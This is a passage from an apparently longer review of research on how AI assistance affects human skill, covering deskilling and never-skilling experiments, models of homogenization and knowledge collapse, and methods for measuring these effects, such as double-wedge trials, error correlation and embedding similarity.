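The Anthropic trial mentioned earlier was a test of never-skilling. Programmers with AI help scored 50% on a quiz and the others 67%, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave the programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. The AI could write the whole solution, but nobody could use it for the quiz. The assisted group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance. The time saved was small partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI.

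The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, so they had practised what those questions tested. A general drop in motivation would not obviously lower debugging scores the most. But the researchers had not planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

They also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the assisted programmers by how they had used the AI:

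| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

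People who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code scored lowest and took the longest, so time spent on a task is a poor measure of practice. The two people in the last row let the AI write their code and still scored highest, apparently because they then worked to understand it. Because the groups were so small and people chose their own approach, the table can only suggest what might work.

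Everyone took the quiz straight after the coding tasks and received $150 whatever they scored. The quiz shows that people learned less about Trio that day, but not whether they would have caught up after a month of using it.

### Logic puzzles and a game

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) paid participants for correct answers. They asked 124 people to put six objects in order using five clues, first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without an AI, and then alone again. Each request to the AI revealed the right place for one object but deducted part of a point. The researchers randomly made this deduction small or large to change how much people used the AI without telling them how to use it.

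People asked for AI help 6.7 times on average when the price was low and 3.3 times when it was high. All three groups got faster at placing objects correctly, by 1.95 objects per minute without AI, 1.66 with expensive AI and 1.32 with cheap AI. This order fits the idea that AI use displaces practice, but the evidence is weak because the difference between cheap AI and no AI passed only a lenient one-sided test at the 10% level. Accuracy in the last phase did not differ, but the cheap-AI group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the no-AI group.

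How long people thought before asking for help predicted their improvement better than how often they asked. In a statistical model, an extra minute of independent work during the 20-minute phase was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers afterwards. The number of requests made no difference once the model accounted for initial ability. This is consistent with lost practice causing the harm, but people who think for longer before asking may also be better learners. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, found that heavy AI users did worse than comparable people, while light users did about as well as those who used none.

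In *Learning with AI Assistance*, Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024) found that AI help improved people's scores in a game while it was on, but they detected neither harm nor benefit from it once it was off. The 189 players had to catch moving targets, some worth more than others, in two eight-minute blocks. An AI that could outplay most people suggested where to click next. Depending on their group, players had this help in the first block, the second, both or neither.

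One explanation is that the players still had to watch the screen and make every move, so the suggestions may have left most of their practice intact. The AI also showed only the next move, not the rest of its plan, which may be why they learned nothing extra from it. Eight minutes is a short time to gain or lose much skill, and a small harm could have gone undetected. Still, the result counts against the idea that all AI help weakens skill.

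### Which parts of a skill fade first

Airline pilots are a better guide to deskilling because they had mastered their skills before automation took over much of the flying. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) cites research by Casner and colleagues (2014), which found that the skills pilots rarely practised in automated cockpits deteriorated, especially cognitive ones such as navigating and remembering procedures.

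*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents another model of practice and decay, with similar results. Its estimated rates of forgetting vary by a factor of about 25, with the physical skills of flying among the slowest to fade and half-learned exam material among the fastest. Each rate comes from a single measurement, so the model's good fit to the data is weak evidence that the model is right.

If thinking skills fade faster than physical ones, AI advice may affect the skills that are more easily lost. A doctor who follows software during a colonoscopy still steers the instrument and may handle it as well as before. But the software does some of the work of spotting growths, a skill the doctor needs most when the software misses one.

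## How narrowing can build on itself across a population

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI stays the same while the people using it change. In practice, companies train new AI systems partly on text, pictures and code that people made with the help of older ones. If that help makes people's work more alike, the next AI learns from a narrower range of human work and may narrow it further. Researchers have built several models of this loop. Some variety disappears at first in all of them, but the loss continues only in some, mainly because the models use different assumptions about how people respond when variety becomes scarce.

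### The effort of explaining what you want

In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023, later revised), Castro, Gao and Martin consider people who could do a task well themselves and an AI that could too. The people differ only in taste. A journalist, for example, might want an article with a particular political slant. She can accept the AI's default article, or spend time on instructions and edits to get closer to what she would have written.

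Let μ be the average preference in the population and σ² the variance of preferences. The user's instructions, *s*, convey her preference only roughly, with error variance *v*. The AI combines them with the average it has learned from its training data, in which preferences have variance σ_A² (at first the same as σ²):

output = *w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × μ, where *w* = σ_A² / (σ_A² + *v*)

This is the best guess anyone could make from such instructions. More detailed instructions have a smaller *v* and so a larger weight *w*, but they take more effort:

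effort = −½ ln(1 − *w*)

Under this formula, raising the weight from 0.8 to 0.9 takes as much effort as raising it from 0.6 to 0.8, and no finite effort gets it to 1. The user chooses how much to explain by minimising the expected squared distance between the output and her preference, plus λ times the effort, where λ measures how strongly she wants to avoid effort. If even the best choice leaves her worse off than doing the task by hand, she works alone.

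People with common tastes accept the default because they have little to gain from explaining what they want. People with unusual tastes explain more, and those with the most unusual tastes may not use the AI at all. Work changes most for the people in between, whose tastes are just close enough to the average for them to settle for the default. In one of the paper's examples, more than 60% of users accept the default. If everyone uses the AI, their outputs vary less than their preferences do.

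### What happens in the next round

Suppose everyone's instructions get a weight of 0.8, and ignore the random errors in them. Someone whose taste is 10 points from the average then produces work 8 points from it. Variance depends on the square of these distances, so it falls to 0.8², or 64%, of its original level. The next rounds depend on what else changes:

| Variance of outputs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
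|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes and AI both stay the same | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Tastes stay the same, AI retrains on the outputs | 64% | 52% | 45% |
| Tastes shift to match the outputs, weight stays at 0.8 | 64% | 41% | 26% |

In the middle row, the AI learns from outputs with only 64% of the original variance. It therefore discounts unusual instructions more, giving the same instructions a weight of 0.64/(0.64 + 0.25), or 0.72. Squaring that weight gives 52% of the original variance. Castro and colleagues study this loop. The variance falls to 41% in the bottom row only if people start preferring what the AI gave them and nothing replenishes the lost variety. The paper leaves that possibility to future work, though it cites an experiment in which writing with a biased language model shifted people's opinions.

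In the full model, people can also change how much they explain. Some make more effort as the AI becomes less responsive, while others give up. If everyone has to use the AI, the outcome depends on the people with the most unusual tastes. If there is a limit to how unusual tastes can be, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds. Without a limit, some people always find the default bad enough to keep explaining, so variety never disappears, though it may shrink towards zero. If extreme tastes are common enough for the variance of preferences to be infinite, the variance of outputs stays infinite too. If preferences follow a bell curve, the researchers expect variety to shrink towards zero but have not proved it.

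This collapse does not happen if people can work by hand and some would rather do so than accept the AI's default. In the paper's simulations, variety then rises and falls in cycles. People with unusual tastes stop using an AI that has become too bland, their work enters the training data, the next AI serves them better, and they return.

People with unusual tastes can escape this narrowing by working without AI only if they can still do the work themselves, which links homogenization to deskilling and never-skilling. If they lose skill, working alone becomes harder, fewer of them stop using the AI, and the next AI is trained on less of their distinctive work. Castro and colleagues point out this danger but do not model how skill fades.

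AI companies could also add human work to the training data directly. In the simulations, adding work from the most unusual 1% of people in each round kept 57% of the original variance. Replacing half the data with work from people near the average kept only 5%, because the AI already produced plenty of similar work.

Experiments on language models support the retraining part of the loop. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained simple word-prediction models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. After 12 rounds, only about a fifth of the rare words remained. Adding 10% fresh human text in each round preserved just under half of them, and adding 30% preserved about three quarters. Keeping all the earlier text prevented the loss altogether, so a company that keeps its old human-written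 data should be much safer than one that replaces it.

Old data has a different weakness, since facts change. In another of Le's experiments, language models learned where 2,000 fictional people lived, 40% of whom moved between rounds. Models that built on their predecessors gave an outdated city for 21% of the people, even with 30% fresh text. These experiments involved no human users, so they show how models lose information but not whether people would stop supplying it.

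### Forgetting that the edges exist

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, focuses on how people choose their sources of knowledge. He represents the truth as a bell-shaped distribution, with well-known ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. In each round, 25 simulated people choose whether to pay for a sample from the whole distribution, pay less for an AI sample, or do nothing. AI samples are never more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle. Public knowledge is an estimate based on the latest 100 samples. People earn more if their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth, and they learn from past earnings which source is worth paying for.

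Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations of ten rounds each, the gap was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price. The discount left the community knowing less because people who bought the cheaper samples filled public knowledge with common ideas.

The narrowing continues from round to round only if each new generation mistakes what the public currently knows for everything there is to know, which moves the AI's cutoff inwards too. Otherwise, public knowledge loses some knowledge at its edges but stays stable. Peterson suggests that the "generations" could also be layers of AI use, as when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article based on an AI-edited encyclopedia entry. These layers could build up within days, but readers who know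 that the original sources exist can still go back to them.

The size of the effect also depends on how much the AI leaves out. The standard cutoff excludes more than 40% of the truth. With a cutoff at two standard deviations, the harm is minimal. Real language models can produce rare ideas, but they may do so too seldom. When Peterson asked two small models to list languages, Italian came up hundreds of times and a sign language only once, although slightly more people use sign languages than speak Italian. This is evidence of a bias towards the familiar, but it comes from two early models and one question, and it does not justify assuming a sharp cutoff.

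### When people stop producing shared knowledge

A third model allows a more drastic outcome, in which a community's shared knowledge disappears. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that good decisions need both general and specific knowledge. A doctor, for example, has to know how a disease works and what is wrong with a particular patient. Working through a case produces both kinds of knowledge, but the doctor benefits mainly from solving the case, while any general insight mostly helps others. If an AI solves the case, the doctor loses the main reason to work through it, and the general insight is never produced.

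Let *X* be the precision of general knowledge, meaning one divided by the variance of the community's error. Let *E* be people's total effort, *g* the general knowledge that each unit of effort yields, and *D* the uncertainty that change in the world adds in each period. Then:

1/*X*(next period) = 1/(*X* + *gE*) + *D*

Effort makes knowledge more precise, while new diseases, treatments and technologies make some of it obsolete. If effort stops, *X* drifts towards zero.

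Whether the community can get trapped at zero depends on ε, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. The critical value is 4. When general knowledge is scarce, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*². The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of *X*, because solving a particular case is worth little to someone who lacks the general knowledge to use the answer. The effort people choose is therefore proportional to *X* raised to the power ε/2, and this exponent equals 2, the exponent for the effort needed, when ε is 4.

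If scarce general knowledge halves again, maintaining it at the new level takes a quarter of the previous effort. When ε is 2, people still make half the previous effort, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. When ε is 6, they make only an eighth, so knowledge keeps declining.

Below 4, better AI advice lowers the long-run level of general knowledge but does not create a trap. Knowledge approaches zero only as the advice approaches perfect accuracy. Above 4, a community with enough general knowledge keeps it, but one that falls below a tipping point loses it all. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a critical accuracy every community loses its general knowledge. In both cases, under a further technical condition, people's long-run welfare falls once the AI becomes accurate enough, so Acemoglu and colleagues consider deliberately making its advice less precise.

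An elasticity of 4 is high, and means that a 10% fall in the reward for effort would cut effort by about a third. The paper does not estimate the real figure, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) treats how strongly people respond to the reward as the main unknown in the argument. Curiosity, professional standards and compulsory training could all keep effort up when the immediate reward falls.

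The result also depends heavily on two other assumptions. One is that specific advice has no value without general knowledge. That seems too strong for an AI that can apply the general knowledge itself, since a patient can benefit from the right drug without anyone nearby understanding how it works. The other is that the AI adds no general knowledge. This is already false in fields such as mathematics, where computers can check an AI's new results. When Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to include a steady flow of knowledge from AI, the zero-knowledge outcome disappears, but better case-by-case advice still lowers the level at which knowledge settles.

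People could provide a similar flow. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is a learner who makes a single choice about effort. Real communities also include experienced people who mainly preserve and pass on knowledge. Robbins compares them to the grandmothers some anthropologists credit with making long human childhoods possible. Their effort does not depend on getting help with a case, so the AI does not displace it. Even a few such people would remove the trap at zero, although a small group might sustain only a low level of knowledge.

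Wider sharing of what people learn also raises general knowledge in the model, but an AI that does the sharing can create another feedback loop, because it learns from beliefs it has already influenced. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model this loop in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. They find that if the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn. They also find that separate AIs trained on local or specialised data do better than a single global one.

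### Whether scarcity brings people back

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that losing general knowledge makes further effort less rewarding. The opposite is also plausible, since knowledge may become more valuable when few people have it. In Peterson's simulations, people who quickly notice the higher returns from rare knowledge seek it out and offset much of the narrowing.

Le shows how a decline in AI accuracy can stop. Suppose that the effort of finding out a fact offsets 0.3 of the value of knowing it, while asking the AI takes no effort. Asking is then the better choice as long as the AI is right more than 70% of the time. But as more people ask, fewer supply fresh facts for the next AI, and its accuracy falls. At 70%, the two choices are equally good and the decline stops. If 5% of facts change between one AI and the next, keeping accuracy at 70% requires about 12% of the training text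 to come from people who found things out for themselves.

In this model, knowledge survives, but people end up no better off than before the AI arrived. This result is known as Rogers' paradox, after a 1988 model of copying. People benefit if they can check the AI's answers with little effort. With a checking cost of 0.05, their average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.93. People who find learning unusually hard can also gain without checking. Le tested these predictions only in simulations, and they hold only if people notice when the AI has become unreliable. In the 2019 experiment, participants who handed pictures to an AI often couldn't tell which ones were hard for them, so real people may go back to working things out themselves too late.

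Narrowing might even help people invent things. In *The Variance Paradox*, Ghafouri (2025) argues that new ideas usually combine old ones, and that AI makes ideas from different fields easier to combine by putting them in a common form. For example, an architect in Seoul could use a support system from a Berlin design because AI tools had given both buildings a similar style. Ghafouri predicts that diversity will first fall and then recover through new combinations, provided people treat the AI's output as raw material instead of simply accepting it.

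If AI halved the number of ideas in circulation from 100 to 50, the number of possible pairs would fall from 4,950 to 1,225. People would need to find the remaining pairs about four times as easy to use to make up for the loss. Combining ideas could become that much easier between fields that previously shared no vocabulary, but this is less likely within a single field. Ghafouri offers a framework with testable predictions but does not measure whether the recovery occurs.

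People could also use the time that AI saves to explore harder problems, and shared knowledge could grow if they published what they learned. Kallel and El Louadi cite workplace studies in which AI helped customer-support agents and professional writers work faster. However, those studies measured output at work and did not track what the saved time added to public knowledge.

### Fewer questions in public

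The best evidence that people are contributing less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites and regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less about topics that ChatGPT covers well.

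This fits the assumption that private AI help displaces public contributions, but it does not show that people know less. Programmers may be solving the same problems in private chats or company documents, which a count of posts on one site would miss. If AI companies train on those chats, the solutions could even reach future users.

Counting human-written text can mislead in the other direction. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them unaided. Software that detects AI-written text would not flag the article, although its list of films came from the AI. Writers have long copied from the same few sources, but AI makes such articles much easier to produce. An AI company that added them to its training data as new human work would partly be training its model on the model's own answers.

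## How to measure these effects over months or years

Researchers have to test people directly to find out whether they know less than they used to, because counting posts or articles can't show this. The obvious approach is to test them before they start using an AI and again a year or two later, without the AI.

This before-and-after comparison can easily mislead. Suppose a trainee radiologist reads 64 of 100 scans correctly before her hospital introduces an AI, and two years later reads 66 correctly without its help. She appears to have gained 2 points, but she also has two more years of experience. If similar trainees who never used the AI went from 64 to 70 over the same period, using it has left her 4 points worse off. People can improve fairly quickly without AI. In the logic-puzzle study by Wu and colleagues, participants who never asked the AI for help did much better on the last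 test than on the first, with only one practice phase in between.

The cases can change as well. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* mentions this objection to the Polish colonoscopy study, in which the patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths doctors find. A written test can also mislead if the second version is easier. Trattner therefore recommends giving everyone the same sets of questions but varying the order of the sets from person to person, so that no set is used only in the "before" test or only in the "after" test.

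Scores recorded while AI is available can't replace a test taken without it. In the logic-puzzle study, AI users scored higher with help than they later did alone, while people who hadn't asked for help did slightly better on the later test.

### Four effects of using an AI

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, replace the before-and-after comparison with four comparisons made at the same date. They depend on whether people have used the AI up to now and whether they have it today. Suppose four groups of similar trainees reach the end of the two years with these average scores:

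| | AI off today | AI on today |
|---|---|---|
| **Never used AI before** | 70 | 80 |
| **Used AI for two years** | 66 | 78 |

The four effects are then:

global effect = long-time users with AI − never-users without it = 78 − 70 = +8

immediate effect = first-time users with AI − never-users without it = 80 − 70 = +10

habituation effect = long-time users with AI − first-time users with AI = 78 − 80 = −2

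skilling effect = long-time users without AI − never-users without it = 66 − 70 = −4

The global effect is what a hospital gains by giving everyone the AI, and it always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. Reporting only the +8 would hide that the benefit is wearing off and that the trainees have become less able to work alone.

The signs of the two effects can suggest what to do. If the immediate effect is negative and habituation is positive, people do worse with the AI at first and improve as they learn to use it, so they probably need training before they use it on real patients. If the immediate effect is positive and habituation is negative, as here, people may have begun to accept bad advice, or they may have tired of the alerts and begun to ignore good advice. Researchers can't tell which from the scores alone, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing people.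 Loss of skill is another possible cause, since a less able reader corrects fewer of the AI's mistakes.

The four effects also help explain why an AI's benefit changes over time. Suppose the AI added 12 points when the trainees first used it and adds 8 now. Habituation accounts for only 2 points of this 4-point fall. The other 2 come from a drop in the immediate effect, from 12 points to 10. Habituation can't explain that drop, because the immediate effect concerns people using the AI for the first time. The trainees may need less help now that they have more experience.

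The measured effect of AI also depends on what people who never used it did instead. In Trattner's hypothetical example, people later score 70% if they practised with AI, 70% if they practised alone and 60% if they did something unrelated. The AI users score the same as people who practised alone and 10 points higher than people who didn't practise. A study of deskilling at work would naturally compare AI users with people who do the same job without the AI.

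### When the benefit seems to grow

Heydari shows that it can be misleading to follow only the AI's users and record how far their scores drop when they work without it. In the example mentioned earlier, the assisted score falls from 90 to 85 and the unaided score from 80 to 70, so the AI's apparent benefit grows from 10 points to 15 while everyone's work gets worse. Comparing the users with a group that never used the AI solves this problem. If that group still scores 80, the global effect has fallen from 10 points to 5, and the skilling effect is −10. The 15-point gap is the global effect minus the skilling effect, or 5 − (−10), so it includes the harm to people's skill as if it were a benefit of the AI. If the group without AI had improved to 84, the global effect would be just 1 point and the skilling effect −14.

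### How rarely trials look for this

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of AI and other algorithmic advice, published between January 2023 and June 2026. All the trials included people who had received the advice more than once, but only 51 (19%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or persisted after people lost the advice. The median trial had 89 participants, who made 28 decisions each, and three quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used made-up cases. The researchers used an AI tool to find and code the papers, and one of them checked the results by hand. She corrected the coding of repeated use in 36 cases, so the exact percentage is less certain than the finding that few trials examined these questions.

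de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, adds that the longer studies have mostly followed people's trust in an AI and how appropriately they rely on it. Neither shows whether people can still do the work. Someone might learn exactly when to trust an AI while forgetting how to manage without it.

The usual ways of randomizing also limit what trials can measure. Many trials assign each person to have AI throughout or not at all, which measures the global effect but not the other three. Another 52 of the 274 trials randomized individual decisions, so the same doctor had AI for some patients and not for others. All the unaided decisions in these trials come from doctors who also use AI, so they can't be compared with those of doctors who never use it.

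This mixing can distort even the estimate of the global effect. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with the AI more often as they get used to it, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and long use raises the chance of agreeing with it by 20 percentage points. The habit then raises accuracy by 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 12 percentage points. A doctor who sees the AI's advice on half of all patients develops only half of the habit, so the trial underestimates the long-run benefit by 6 points.

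### The stepped double wedge

Measuring all four effects requires some people to start using the AI late and others to lose it early. Medical researchers already use "stepped wedge" trials, in which groups start a treatment at different times. *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2019) shows how to use staggered starts to measure habituation. One of its examples is a programme that mailed households reports on their energy use. The first report cut consumption, but the effect shrank sharply after a few more.

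Wang and Baiocchi add staggered withdrawals, which make it a double wedge. They also derive how many people to put in each group so as to keep the total squared error of the four estimates as small as possible in the worst case. For a year-long trial with 200 clinicians, their formula gives roughly this plan:

| Group | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
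| Always assisted | AI | AI | AI | AI | 30 |
| Never assisted | – | – | – | – | 36 |
| Start in quarter 2 | – | AI | AI | AI | 24 |
| Start in quarter 3 | – | – | AI | AI | 25 |
| Start in quarter 4 | – | – | – | AI | 29 |
| Stop in quarter 2 | AI | – | – | – | 17 |
| Stop in quarter 3 | AI | AI | – | – | 18 |
| Stop in quarter 4 | AI | AI | AI | – | 21 |

Each effect is estimated as the difference between two group averages. In quarter 3, 51 clinicians have had AI all along (the always-assisted group and those who won't stop until quarter 4), 65 have never had it, 25 have just started and 18 have just stopped. The global effect is the average for those who have had AI all along minus the average for those who have never had it. The immediate effect is the average for those who have just started minus the average for those who have never had it, and the skilling effect is the average for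 those who have just stopped minus that same average. The habituation effect is the average for those who have had AI all along minus the average for those who have just started.

The drawback is that each estimate uses only part of the sample. In quarter 3, 116 of the 200 clinicians help to estimate the global effect. By quarter 4 only 66 do, and the skilling effect depends on comparing 21 clinicians with 36. A trial that randomized everyone to have AI always or never would use all 200 throughout. Compared with randomizing each decision, the double wedge removes the bias but adds random error. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of the growing habit of agreement, the double wedge needed at least 175 people to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomizing each decision when the habit was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. The simulations covered only the global effect.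 Randomizing each decision offers no straightforward way to measure the other three effects, however large the trial.

### What the design assumes

The estimates are unbiased only if assignment to groups is random, the AI affects patients only through the clinician's decisions, and the AI stays the same during the trial. Over two years, however, many companies would update their software several times, and a chatbot may also adapt to its user. A hospital could keep one version for the whole trial, but clinicians might then miss improvements that help patients.

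People must also not change their behaviour in anticipation of what comes next. Basse and colleagues point out that participants may do this if they know their schedule. A doctor who knows that the AI will be removed in March may start practising without it in February, which would hide some of the loss of skill. Telling people about each change only shortly before it happens would reduce this problem.

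The hardest assumption to meet in a hospital is that clinicians don't affect each other. A clinician who uses AI may tell a colleague who doesn't what the software tends to notice, or warn that it is often wrong. The never-assisted group then learns from the AI second-hand, which can hide an effect on skill. This also makes the groups' answers more alike, which is a serious problem for a study of homogenization. Clinicians can also affect each other through their patients. If the AI leads some doctors to send more patients to intensive care, fewer beds remain for other doctors' patients.

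Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole hospitals or clinics to the same schedule when colleagues are likely to influence each other. This keeps most conversations within a group, but the trial then needs many more people.

It may also be difficult to find people willing to go without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that randomly assigned whether programmers could use AI on each task. A growing share of programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR was measuring speed and concluded that its results were unreliable, partly because the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. A study of skill that asked people to avoid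 AI for two years could end up with an even more unusual never-assisted group. Those who stayed might enjoy working without AI or be especially good at it, which would make the AI users look deskilled by comparison.

Higher pay might persuade more people to stay, but METR can't tell how much of the problem was money because it had also cut its rate from $150 to $50 an hour. Trattner recommends reporting how many people leave each group and checking how the result would change if those who left had done worse or better than those who stayed. Equal dropout rates don't rule out bias, because the best performers could leave one group and the worst another.

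### Tracking what people know that the AI doesn't

People's scores without AI help measure how much they can do alone, but not whether they can still correct the AI. To measure that, researchers need to know what the AI would have recommended in cases where nobody saw its advice. Wang and Baiocchi describe "silent" deployment, in which the software records a recommendation for every case but shows it only to people meant to have help.

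Once the correct answers are known, researchers can calculate the share of the AI's errors that a person gets right unaided. In the 100 scans from the earlier example, the person was right on 12 of the AI's 20 errors, or 60%. The next table shows two ways that person might change over the years:

| | At the start | Weaker in general | Closer to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the 80 scans the AI gets right | 58 | 50 | 64 |
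| Right on the 20 scans the AI gets wrong | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Total right | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Share of AI errors caught | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Person and AI both wrong | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Both wrong if errors were independent | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Excess joint error | 2 | 2 | 8 |

A person whose mistakes become more like the AI's can keep the same total score but catch only half as many of the AI's mistakes as before. The last row of the table, excess joint error, distinguishes this from a general decline in skill. If the person is wrong on 30% of scans and the AI on 20%, both would be wrong on 6% by chance. Excess joint error is any overlap beyond that. It stays at 2 percentage points when the person gets worse in general, but rises to 8 when their mistakes move towards the AI's.

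Overall accuracy can hide a large drop on the questions an AI gets wrong. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions in groups of three, and each group's most common answer counted. The groups' overall accuracy was 62.5% without AI help and 61.7% with three suggested answers from an AI. But on the questions the AI got wrong when working alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The researchers didn't randomize who had help, and the suggestions were on the screen at the time, so the drop may reflect over-reliance and is weak evidence of lost knowledge. A long-term study would need to measure both kinds of accuracy while people work without AI.

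As the AI improves, the share of its errors that a person catches can drop even if the person has forgotten nothing, because a new version may have fixed the errors that were easiest for a human to spot. Testing people every year on errors from the same old version would show whether they have changed, while testing them on the current version's errors shows how much they can still contribute.

Good AIs also make few errors, which makes it hard to measure how often people catch them. If an AI is right 95% of the time, 1,000 ordinary cases contain 50 errors. If someone catches 60% of those, the estimate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 400 errors, the margin shrinks to about 5. Heydari recommends testing people on the AI's blind spots, which researchers can do by collecting cases it is known to get wrong. They should mix in plenty of ordinary cases, or people may learn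 to look for something odd in every case.

### Whether people make the same mistakes as each other

To see whether colleagues are becoming more alike, researchers can give them all the same cases and compare their errors. If two people are each wrong on a share *e* of the cases, and both wrong on a share *b*, the correlation between their errors is:

*r* = (*b* − *e*²) / [*e*(1 − *e*)]

Suppose two colleagues are each wrong on 30 of the 100 scans. If they share 9 of those errors, the number expected by chance, their correlation *r* is zero. If they share 15, it is about 0.29. The average *r* over all pairs of colleagues determines how many independent opinions the group effectively provides.

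This correlation is usually above zero even without AI, since some scans are hard for everyone. A rise doesn't prove that AI is the cause, because new training or guidelines can also make people's judgments more alike. Researchers should compare how much the correlation rises among AI users and never-users over the same period. They should also measure the share of AI errors that each person catches, since people may be converging on the truth.

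### Measuring whether texts are more alike

Stories and essays have no right answers, so researchers usually measure how similar they are. A program called an encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average over all pairs measures how alike the texts are. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this method week by week to compare petitions written with and without access to the AI tool.

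The average similarity between texts can change for reasons unrelated to what people think. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examined an earlier study by Liu, which had found that conservatives' comments on Reddit, an online forum, became more alike after late 2022 than the earlier trend predicted, while liberals' comments changed far less. But the conservatives' comments had also been getting shorter until 2022, when their length levelled off. To measure the effect of length, Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths. With one common encoder, the average similarity was 0.904 for the first 10 words and 0.968 for the first 150, a difference eight times the size of the original finding.

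Liu and Shu then replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, regardless of author or date. These shuffled comments still reproduced 81% of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals. When they compared only comments of similar length, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also reviewed 31 studies that used this kind of measure, including Liu's own and one on petitions. None of the 12 that followed texts over time clearly corrected the similarity scores for length.

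Researchers often correct embeddings by subtracting the average embedding and rescaling what is left, but this can reverse a finding. When Liu and Shu did this to the stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the AI-assisted stories appeared more varied than the others, although they had appeared less varied under every encoder without the correction. Liu and Shu recommend comparing texts within bands of similar length and reporting the shuffled comparison beside the main result.

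Texts can also become more similar because people are writing about the same topic, not because they think more alike. On Reddit, similarity rose in the weeks of major political events and was back to normal by the sixth week. Giving everyone the same writing task avoids this problem, but answers to the same question are always somewhat alike. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72, while answers to unrelated questions scored about 0.11. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't show convergence by itself.

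The choice of average also matters. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) tested many measures on collections whose diversity the researchers already knew. The usual average over pairs worked well on simulated data, but on real text its correlation with the true diversity fell by about half. Several alternatives did better, including the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different items a collection contains. But the Vendi score doesn't solve the length problem, so it makes sense to use more than one measure and have people read a sample of the texts.

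### Why 1,225 pairs are not 1,225 observations

Fifty stories make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. Each story appears in 49 of them, so one very strange story lowers 49 similarity scores at once. Treating the pairs as independent observations therefore makes the result look far more certain than it is.

Fifty stories form 1,225 pairs, and each pair shares a story with 96 others. Suppose the similarity scores of two pairs correlate at 0.2 if the pairs share a story, and not at all otherwise. The variance of the average score is then 1 + 96 × 0.2, or about 20, times what it would be if the pairs were independent. The 1,225 pairs contain as much information about the average as about 61 independent pairs would, and the true margin of error is about 4.5 times the one calculated by assuming independence.

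Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, avoid this mistake with a method called the jackknife. They leave out one writer, recalculate the average similarity, put the writer back and repeat this for everyone. If *n* is the number of writers, *M*ᵢ the average without writer *i*, and *M* the mean of all these averages, then:

standard error² = (*n* − 1)/*n* × the sum of (*M*ᵢ − *M*)²

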